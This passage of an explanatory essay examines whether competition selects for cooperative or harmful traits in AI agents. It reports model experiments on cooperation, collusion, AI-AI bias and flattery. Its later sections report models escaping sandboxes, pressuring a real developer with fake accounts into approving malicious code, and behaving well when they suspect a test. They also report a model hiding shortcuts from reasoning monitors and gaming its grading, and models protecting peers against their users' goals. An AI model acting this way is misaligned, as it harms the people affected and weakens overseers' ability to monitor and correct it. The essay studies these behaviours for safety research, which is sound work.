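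If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under its exception for rivals, that would be more direct evidence of racing, since OpenAI would have to announce the change and confirm what the rival had done. It would still not distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. To tell them apart, researchers would have to observe how a developer responds when its rivals have verifiably become more careful. In September 2026, AI companies were discussing whether to audit one another. If audits confirmed that everyone's safeguards were strong, a developer in a stag hunt would keep its own in place, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would relax them to pull ahead.

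## Whether AI agents cooperate, and with whom

Researchers can have AI agents play the same game thousands of times, whereas they can't rerun the competition between AI companies. Repeated games let them test two predictions from Hendrycks's textbook, that competing AIs could fall into mutual defection and that AIs could cooperate with one another and leave people out. The second prediction requires AIs that choose whom to cooperate with, because an agent that defected against everyone couldn't join a coalition against people.

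Neither prediction holds generally for today's language models. Recent models nearly always defect in a single-round game if researchers tell them to maximize their own points. Many cooperate when the game repeats or they can sign contracts, and models from different developers behave very differently.

### A society of donors

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, followed agents over several generations. Twelve copies of one model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give units to a partner, who received twice the amount given. No two agents met twice, so donors could benefit from giving only through their reputation. Donors saw how much the recipient had last given, and how generous that agent's earlier partners had been. Agents would end with 10 units each if nobody gave anything, and with an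 average of 30,720 if every donor gave everything.

The six richest agents then stayed on, and six new ones wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations, five times for each model. Wealth grew for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable growth for Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell for GPT-4o in all five runs. In the three Claude runs that succeeded, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 percent on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern resembles a stag hunt.

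In the terms of the Price equation, Claude's improvement may have come from transmission rather than selection, because Claude tends to make a strategy more generous when it rewrites one. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

A control group without selection would show how much of the change came from rewriting. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included one in an arithmetic experiment. The researchers replaced agents at random, so no instructions had an advantage, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the instructions of the replaced agents. Average accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent over 25 rounds, though with only ten runs this could be chance.

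### Repeated games and tournaments

Older models could be very unforgiving. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's models in games of known length in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. Their 2023 preprint describes 1,224 ten-round games among GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including 63 from the prisoner's dilemma family. If a partner defected once and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again. But when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in the third round. Backward induction also leads to defection in a game of known length, so GPT-4 might have behaved differently in an open-ended one.

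In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which chance determined the length of each match. Most tournaments had 24 players, with two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. After each of five phases, strategies that scored well could gain copies and the others could lose them. The table shows how often the more advanced pair of models cooperated.

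| Chance that a match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 85% | 88% |
| **25%** | 77% | 87% |
| **75%** | 2% | 96% |

With the payoffs in these tournaments, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least one-half. Gemini's switch to defection in the last row therefore fits the theory. Selection favored the switch, and Gemini grew from two copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase.

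This is a clear case of competition eliminating a cooperative model, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the matches in this one had a three-in-four chance of ending after each round, which is higher than in most business relationships. In another tournament, where matches were longer and most of the players were Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, all three models cooperated more than 90 percent of the time.

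### What newer models do

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and told each model to maximize its own points. In a single round, five of the six defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperating earn more points than defecting: repeated play, reputations, contracts, and mediators that announce in advance how they will play for anyone who delegates the choice to them.

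A contract can make cooperation the dominant strategy in a prisoner's dilemma. In one version of the game, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay its partner 2. The defector then ends with 1 and the partner with 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

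In the next table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which models that score well become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Single round** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Changing partners, with their own records visible** | 0.32 | Not calculated |
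| **Changing partners, with a longer chain of records visible** | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made cooperation rarer in the single-round game and nearly universal under repetition, mediation and contracts. This supports the textbook's view that the rules of the game matter more than good intentions. But the calculation only changed the shares of six existing models, so it can't show whether a new model could exploit the cooperators.

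Reputation worked worst, although agents that often meet strangers would depend on it. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which is nearly the opposite of the indirect reciprocity in Nowak's rules.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in almost 52,000 trials. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 percent for people in one-shot experiments. It also changed between model generations, falling from 50 to 1.5 percent among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8 to 57 percent among Google's Flash models. The ranking of models in the 2024 donor experiment is therefore weak evidence of how their successors will behave.

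These rates aren't fully comparable, because the most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, once in each combination, while the smaller models also played one another. Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate depends heavily on its opponents, because it cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 percent after its partner defected. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2 percent of the time even after its partner cooperated, so its overall rate doesn't depend much on its opponents.

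Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, which probably explains much of the difference from the single-round results in *CoopEval*. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 responded strongly to their partner's strategy, and more strongly than models without reasoning did.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested which strategies succeed, not which ones models choose. Four newer models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral programs for the prisoner's dilemma, using three kinds of prompt. In each of 500 runs per combination of model and prompt, a population of 12 agents evolved until one attitude took over. When the three attitudes started equally common and agents made no mistakes, aggression took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs,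 depending on the combination, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong, aggression won between 52 and 77 percent of the time. Eight of 12 agents would win two-thirds of the time by chance, and aggression did better than that in only three of the 12 combinations. The errors mostly removed the advantage of cooperation without giving aggression a consistent one.

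Better planning could also help aggressors. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticized and rewrote its own strategies, aggressive strategies' share of wins in the balanced population rose from 2 to 23 percent. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites simulations by Willis and colleagues with hundreds of agents, in which newer models made the outcome worse for the group. Nobody has established whether the size of the population or the way strategies spread accounts for the difference.

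### Sharing a lake

Many real collective action problems involve a resource that several users can exhaust. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Suppose the lake starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If one of them takes 20 tons a month instead, the fish run out in the third month.

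The greedy agent then ends up with a little over 50 tons, whereas restraint would have brought it 120 in a year. So overfishing can hurt even the agent that does it, unlike defection in a single prisoner's dilemma. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites GovSim as evidence that groups of language models can deplete a shared resource, and warns that agents that hold back lose out to those that don't. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents shared an energy reserve, each with the goal of keeping its own electricity on. The researchers describe the agents' overuse of the reserve as self-defeating.

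Such a collapse could come from selfishness or from poor foresight. A prompt described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) can help distinguish the two. It gives agents the catch size that would shrink the stock if everyone took that much. Agents that overfished only because they hadn't worked this out should then stop.

A collapse can also happen because there isn't enough for everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) varies the size of the lake for this reason. Together, five agents need 35 tons a round. The largest lake can supply 50, so running out means they failed to cooperate. The smallest ends up supplying only 28, enough for four, so one agent has to drop out unless the group finds resources elsewhere.

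Agents sometimes make sacrifices for a group. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports cases, documented by the research organization METR, in which some agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to benefit the others. These cases don't show how often this happens.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

Cooperation among sellers can be a cartel. Suppose two sellers buy a product for 6 per unit and share 100 customers equally, with each customer buying one unit. Each seller earns 50 if both charge 7. If they agree to charge 10 instead, each earns 200, and the customers together pay 300 more.

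In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Concern about price wars helped keep prices high, and small changes to innocuous phrases in the prompt substantially affected how high they went. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several products divided the market among themselves.

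This is good evidence that AI agents can cooperate in ways that harm people, but not that they side with other AIs against people. The extra profit goes to the agents' owners, so the conflict is between sellers and customers. The arrangements that worked in *CoopEval* could make this conflict worse, since a contract that fines defectors could also be used to fine sellers who cut prices. Vallinder and Hughes therefore asked how to build agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against people.

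Favouritism towards AIs would be closer to what Hendrycks fears. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), models chose between two texts about the same product or academic paper, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They mostly preferred the model's text. The researchers warn of implicit discrimination against humans in general. But a preference for a familiar style would also produce this result, and a person could benefit from it by having a model write their text, so the people most at risk are those who write their own.

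*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tested group loyalty more directly. Sixty-four agents in two groups divided rewards between members of their own group and the other group. In some runs, the researchers described the other group as entirely human. They report a bias that depends on whether the agents believe they are dealing with people. This resembles the hostility to outsiders that Hendrycks expects from group selection, though it appeared without any evolution in the experiment. The agents could have learned the bias from human writing about groups.

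*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that every model in the study acted to protect another model, even when this overrode the goals its users had given it. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models might be imitating human concern for others, avoiding harm to agents in general, or showing something like "AI solidarity". Under the first two explanations, models might also protect people, so only the third clearly supports the prediction that AIs will leave people out. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to compare how far a model goes to protect another AI with how far it goes to protect a person.

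### What the games can show

Language models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may respond to its name instead of its payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026). When the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated nearly every time, whatever the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", the same models played a noisy mixture of both. Akata et al. and Affonso used neutral letters, which makes their results more reliable on this point, though a model might still recognize the game from its payoffs.

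*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that results can also change when researchers describe the same payoffs in moral terms or present the history of play in a different format. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it could see one past round and 25 percent when it could see 80, while Gemma-3-12B stayed at 100 percent.

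*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared models' behavior with an evolutionary calculation. In all 80 versions of the calculation, defection became more common as the stakes rose. Taken together, the models defected less as the stakes rose, contrary to the theory, mainly because of GPT and Grok.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorization can't explain their results, because the length of each match was uncertain and earlier research contained no games between such models. This is convincing for Gemini, which changed its play when the matches became very short, but less convincing for GPT-4o mini, which cooperated most when cooperation had the lowest payoff.

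Habits learned from text can still matter. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that models' behaviour in games predicts how well they do scientific work in teams. But a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 often misled its opponents in Payne's crisis simulations.

### Manners or stable cooperation

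The final round of a game helps show whether cooperation is only a habit. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. Selection could favour Gemini's approach, even though Claude is the more pleasant partner.

Suppose one kind of agent, the courteous one, always cooperates for nine rounds and then cooperates 57 percent of the time in the tenth. Another, the late defector, cooperates for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth. With the payoffs Affonso used, an agent's average score in a match would be:

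| | Courteous partner | Late-defecting partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Courteous agent** | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| **Late defector** | 30.3 | 28.0 |

A late defector scores higher than a courteous agent against either kind of partner, but a population of late defectors scores lower than a population of courteous agents. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so courtesy would disappear if people copied the agents that scored the most points. Real customers might pay more for an agent that keeps its word to the end, but none of these experiments let customers decide which agents survive.

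An experiment to test both possibilities could start with the method in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026). That method gives a familiar game a new story and labels, and in another version changes the payoffs so that the textbook answer is no longer the best choice. The researchers would then choose which agents' instructions to copy based on customers' payments, with random copying as a control, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment. Finally, they would add a few defectors.

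| Change | If cooperation is a learned habit | If cooperation is stable because it pays |
|---|---|---|
| **New story and labels, same payoffs** | It may disappear | It continues |
| **Payoffs that make cooperation a losing choice** | It may continue at first | It stops |
| **Defectors join, and customers' payments decide who is copied** | Defectors spread | Defectors die out |

The same experiment could test whether agents favour other AIs. Researchers would tell half the agents that their partner was a person, while keeping the payoffs and the speed of replies the same. If those agents cooperated less, that would be evidence of favouritism. If they cooperated less only when the supposed person replied slowly, the cause would be the delay, which people could reduce by having their own agents reply for them.

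## Whether competition selects for traits that harm people

In a real market, customers decide which AIs to pay for and developers which to build on. Hendrycks expects competition to push these decisions towards AIs with traits that harm people. Boudry expects the same decisions to remove such traits, because AI companies retrain models that they catch deceiving people. He argues that deception would evolve in a Darwinian way only if deceptive AIs beat honest ones over many generations, passed on their deceptiveness, and spread more because of it in the conditions they actually face.

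Suppose AIs with a harmful trait leave a fraction *a* more copies than other AIs, and developers then retrain a fraction *d* of those copies so that they lose the trait. While the trait is rare, it spreads only if

(1 + *a*)(1 − *d*) > 1.

In the Price equation, *a* determines the selection term and *d* the transmission term. If customers avoid AIs with the trait, *a* is negative and the trait dies out even if developers do nothing. If customers like the trait, *a* is positive, and the outcome depends on whether developers notice the trait and are willing to remove it. Boudry treats retraining as another form of selection against deception, but retraining and selection are better treated separately, because a trait can attract customers while developers are trying to remove it.

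### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025) provide the most direct evidence for Hendrycks's view. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained language models to win over an audience and then checked whether the models had become more harmful. The title refers to an essay by the writer Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch's name for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

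El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They used real products, candidates and stories, and told the models to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different personalities, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of this audience chose. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, GPT-4o checked the models' text about 1,024 new items per task for harmful content.

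The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent would mean that the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| | Trained model's win rate | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, sales** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Llama, sales** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Qwen, elections** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Llama, elections** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
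| **Qwen, social media** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Llama, social media** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts also rose for both models. Only one of the ten comparisons showed a decrease, in Llama's social media disinformation. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925. This preference doesn't mean people liked the false claims, which appeared in fewer than 3% of the pitches.

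Some of these changes are very small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, which could easily be chance, and its win rate hardly changed. Its social media posts are the strongest case, with about 17 false posts before training and 49 afterwards.

Even there, the audience's choices can't explain the whole increase. El and Zou kept one of every two posts, so even if the audience had picked the false post whenever it could, the share of false posts in the training material would at most have doubled, from 1.7 to 3.3 percent. The trained model's share of false posts was 4.8 percent. Unless Qwen made more errors on the training stories than on the new ones, the rest of the rise came from transmission, which here means what the model learned from the winning posts and carried over to other stories.

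In one of El and Zou's examples, the untrained model described a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, without giving the number of victims. The model trained with text feedback wrote that 80 people had died, while the article reported at least 78 deaths. In another example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. The models may have learned that audiences prefer specific details, and made some up. False claims would then have spread alongside specificity, much as a harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one on a chromosome.

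The audience saw only the posts and pitches, so it could not check them. A real customer who receives a case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review, but someone who reads a post about a distant bombing will probably never learn that a figure in it was wrong. The experiment therefore probably overestimates the danger more in sales than on social media.

It also leaves out developers' attempts to correct the problem. If every win led to one new copy, the trained Qwen model would produce about 1.35 copies on social media for each copy the untrained one produced. Developers would have to retrain about a quarter of the trained model's copies in every generation to stop it from spreading. They might have little reason to do so. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the harm of disinformation, and a company may face consequences only if a court finds it liable.

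### Flattery in GPT-4o

Something similar happened to a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The updated model flattered people, praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt something was slightly off, but users in trials liked the update, so the company released it. OpenAI withdrew it within days and said the new signal had weakened another that had been limiting flattery.

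Selection worked at two levels here. Users' approval favoured flattering answers, and OpenAI then removed the version of the model that flattered most. If the population consists of models, users' ratings affect the transmission term, because they change what a new version inherits from the old one, and the withdrawal belongs to the selection term. People controlled copying throughout, as Boudry would stress, and they still produced a trait that OpenAI hadn't wanted. But they removed it quickly, because it was obvious to anyone who used the product.

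GPT-4o itself was harder to remove. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some because they had come to think of it as a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. This attachment made the model fitter by keeping it in use longer, as in Hendrycks's example of the AI that imitates a dead relative.

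The parallel is loose, though, because the version users defended in August was not the April update, and some of them simply preferred how it wrote or had built their work around it. OpenAI also eventually withdrew the model. The episode is better evidence that attachment can delay a model's withdrawal than that it can prevent it.

### A trait that became rarer

Boudry can point to a large improvement in how Claude models behave in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI away from other systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox to see whether its models would use credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of the test scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Another recent model, Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3 percent.

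*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding security flaws in software and escapes its sandbox less often. If the sandbox tests are accurate, this counts against the biologists' worry that breeding AIs for ability makes them harder to control.

The improvement was a 92 percent fall between versions of one company's model, so it belongs mainly to transmission. If developers reduced a trait that much in every generation, the trait could spread only if AIs with it were copied more than twelve times as often as those without it, and few traits are likely to be worth that much to customers.

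Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to act, however. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 records that by September the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, because incidents of this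 kind had made it less certain.

Such behaviour embarrasses a developer and alarms its customers, who have their own credentials to protect. Competition and safety therefore favoured the same change. The result doesn't show what a developer would do about a trait that customers enjoy or that harms only outsiders.

Refusals are a more worrying case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is also available to the general public as Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse. Pogorelec reports that in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests than before, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. If so, the safeguards have become more accurate, which benefits everyone. But customers notice immediately when an AI refuses a harmless request, and can't easily tell whether it has also begun to accept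 more dangerous ones, so a less careful developer could win the same customers by loosening its safeguards.

### Whether developers can see what they select

A low rate of bad behaviour in tests is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. XenoSpectrum writes that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

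The difference could be very large. Suppose Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96 percent of the sandbox scenarios. If its suspicion made no difference, it would use outside files in about 3 percent of real cases too. If it used them only in the 4 percent of scenarios where it didn't suspect a test, it did so in about 78 percent of those scenarios. Nothing suggests that the true figure is that high, but the test result alone can't rule it out.

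Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so it can't be assumed to hold back in real use and be safer there than in tests. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as evidence of a real problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

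Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. Investigators examined the models' internal workings during automated audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the change in those choices. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already listed as a limitation that awareness of tests might be more common than the company believed.

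If awareness of being tested explains much of the improvement, later models have inherited a habit of behaving well in tests rather than the trait Anthropic intended to pass on, and their behaviour elsewhere has changed less. Müller and colleagues expect breeding to go wrong in roughly this way.

Google came across an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

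In this case the population consists of attempts at a task. Attempts in which the model took a shortcut lost reward if it admitted the shortcut but not if it stayed silent, so selection favoured silence. This comes close to meeting Boudry's conditions, because silent attempts beat open ones over many rounds of training, the model kept the habit, and the habit increased its reward in the conditions it faced. Nobody wanted this result, and it arose without any AIs escaping human control.

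Google found the mistake only because it could recognize a shortcut without relying on the model's own account. It cites the mistake as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Developers often have one AI monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, which could let a harmful trait spread when it would otherwise have become rarer. Suppose a harmful trait brings 10 percent more copies, and developers notice it in 30 percent of the AIs that have it and fix half of those. They then correct 15 percent of the copies, and the trait becomes rarer by about 6 percent per generation. If they noticed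 it in only 15 percent and still fixed half of those, they would correct 7.5 percent, and the trait would spread by almost 2 percent per generation.

All these calculations assume that people decide which AIs to copy, but Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization.

### What would settle the question

A harmful trait can become rarer even though competition favours it. In the next table, the share of AIs that deceive people falls from 10 percent to about 8 percent in one generation, for two different reasons.

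| | Customers reward deception | Customers punish deception |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies per deceptive AI, if an honest AI leaves 1** | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| **Deceptive share after copying** | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| **Deceptive copies that developers correct** | One-third | None |
| **Deceptive share at the end** | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| **Share one generation later, without any correction** | 10.0% | 6.6% |

If customers reward deception, Hendrycks is right about the pressure, and the good result lasts only as long as developers keep up their work, which a company under pressure from its rivals might cut back. If customers punish deception, the improvement continues without any effort by developers. Researchers would have to measure selection and transmission separately to decide between these accounts.

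One way to measure selection would be to give random groups of customers versions of an AI that differ in one trait, such as how readily it flatters, and see which version people keep using. OpenAI ran trials of this general kind before it released the GPT-4o update. Such a trial would have to last months, because a person may enjoy flattery for a week and then stop using the product after acting on bad advice. It would also need to include traits that harm only outsiders, such as a sales agent's false claims about a competitor, since customers have the least reason to punish those.

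Two changes would make El and Zou's experiment more informative about competition. One is to train some models on randomly chosen posts instead of the winning ones. If disinformation rose just as much, the audience's preferences would not be the cause. The other is to let the audience read the original article. If false posts then stopped winning, giving readers better information would do more good than restraint among developers.

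Measuring transmission requires knowing how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. Researchers could check records of its ordinary work for the same behaviour, or suppress the internal signs of suspicion and rerun the sandbox scenarios. If Mythos 5.2 still used outside files only about 3 percent of the time, Anthropic would have removed most of the habit. If the rate rose back towards 39 percent, Anthropic would mainly have taught the model to behave well when someone might be watching.

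## How other courses teach multi-agent risk

Outside the Center for AI Safety, students usually learn about multi-agent risk from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the ways groups of AI agents can go wrong. It was published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on cooperation among AIs and people. The paper's 44 authors include Jan Kulveit, Edward Hughes and The Anh Han, though they don't necessarily all agree with every claim. The Center for AI Safety now lists the paper as further reading on the textbook's website.

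### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in only two.

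Conflict, in the broad sense, is a failure of agents with different goals to cooperate when some other outcome would have been a Pareto improvement. It need not involve violence. For example, an AI assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If everyone's assistant did this, hardly anyone could book a table.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found the software raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors and by 9 percent across all markets with competition. They consider this strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude.

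The same game can produce either conflict or collusion. Two petrol stations that keep undercutting each other have failed to cooperate, but if they stop undercutting, drivers pay more. Hammond and colleagues therefore first ask whether people want the agents to cooperate. The stations' payoff table doesn't show this because it leaves out the drivers, just as the textbook's example of two shopkeepers leaves out their customers.

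Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AIs get better at communicating and predicting one another. But conflict and collusion could get worse, since a more capable agent may be better at pursuing its own interests at others' expense.

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven factors that make these failures more likely. Agents may have different information, struggle to make promises that others believe, or be open to attack. Errors can spread through networks, and agents that adapt to one another can set off runaway feedback. A group may develop goals or abilities that none of its members has, and selection may favour harmful traits. To show how errors spread, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. At first the model could answer about 96 percent of factual questions correctly from the text. By the eighth rewrite it could answer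 fewer than 60 percent, although nothing in the experiment rewarded inaccuracy.

### A smaller claim about selection

Hendrycks treats selection as the reason to expect AIs in general to be selfish, whereas Hammond and colleagues treat it as one of seven factors. They write that competition plausibly gave humans traits like vengefulness, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders, and that these traits "could also be selected for" in AIs that learn in competitive settings, such as training that rewards an agent for beating others.

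Suppose an agent can either earn 5 while its rival also earns 5, or earn 4 while its rival earns 1. A developer who rewards the agent's own earnings will train it to choose the first option, but one who rewards its lead over the rival will train it to choose the second, because a lead of 3 is better than a tie. Whether the agent learns to act spitefully therefore depends on which reward the developer chooses.

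Markets can also reward being ahead of competitors, for instance when customers buy only the best product, so the example doesn't refute Hendrycks. But it turns his general prediction into a question researchers can test. Hammond and colleagues treat it as an open question whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. They also expect training that rewards cooperation to make cooperative agents more likely.

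A class that reads both texts will meet the word "selection" in two senses. Hammond and colleagues consider the most obvious selection pressure on today's AIs to be gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score in training. Gradient descent can change a single model with no rivals, whereas Hendrycks's argument needs a population in which some AIs spread faster than others. Evidence that training has given one model an undesirable behaviour therefore doesn't yet show that competition among AIs favours that behaviour.

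Teachers should also check the case studies against the original research. Hammond and colleagues report that Claude agents cooperated at a steady 80 to 90 percent in Vallinder and Hughes's donor experiment. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which even the successful Claude groups began by giving away only about half of what they had.

### Courses about cooperation

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI* is an eight-week online course entirely about interactions among AIs and people. Its third unit, *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, assigns four parts of Hammond and colleagues' work, including the one on selection pressures. Students have almost four hours for the unit, including an hour and 20 minutes for these parts.

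The foundation suggests that game theory suits a few high-stakes interactions, while complex systems theory may suit very large numbers of interactions that each matter little. On that view, game theory would suit a nuclear crisis, and complex systems theory would suit a market with millions of shopping agents. In one exercise, students propose three measures that could have limited a disaster such as the Flash Crash of 2010.

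The Cooperative AI Foundation's fourth unit, *4 Cooperative Agents*, returns to evolution with *Evolution of Trust*, an interactive game by Nicky Case. Students watch strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma compete and spread, then explain which features of the environment helped each one succeed. Cooperative strategies win in some environments and lose in others, so the game teaches a different lesson from Hendrycks's argument about selfish AIs. His 2023 paper is not on the reading list for the third or fourth unit.

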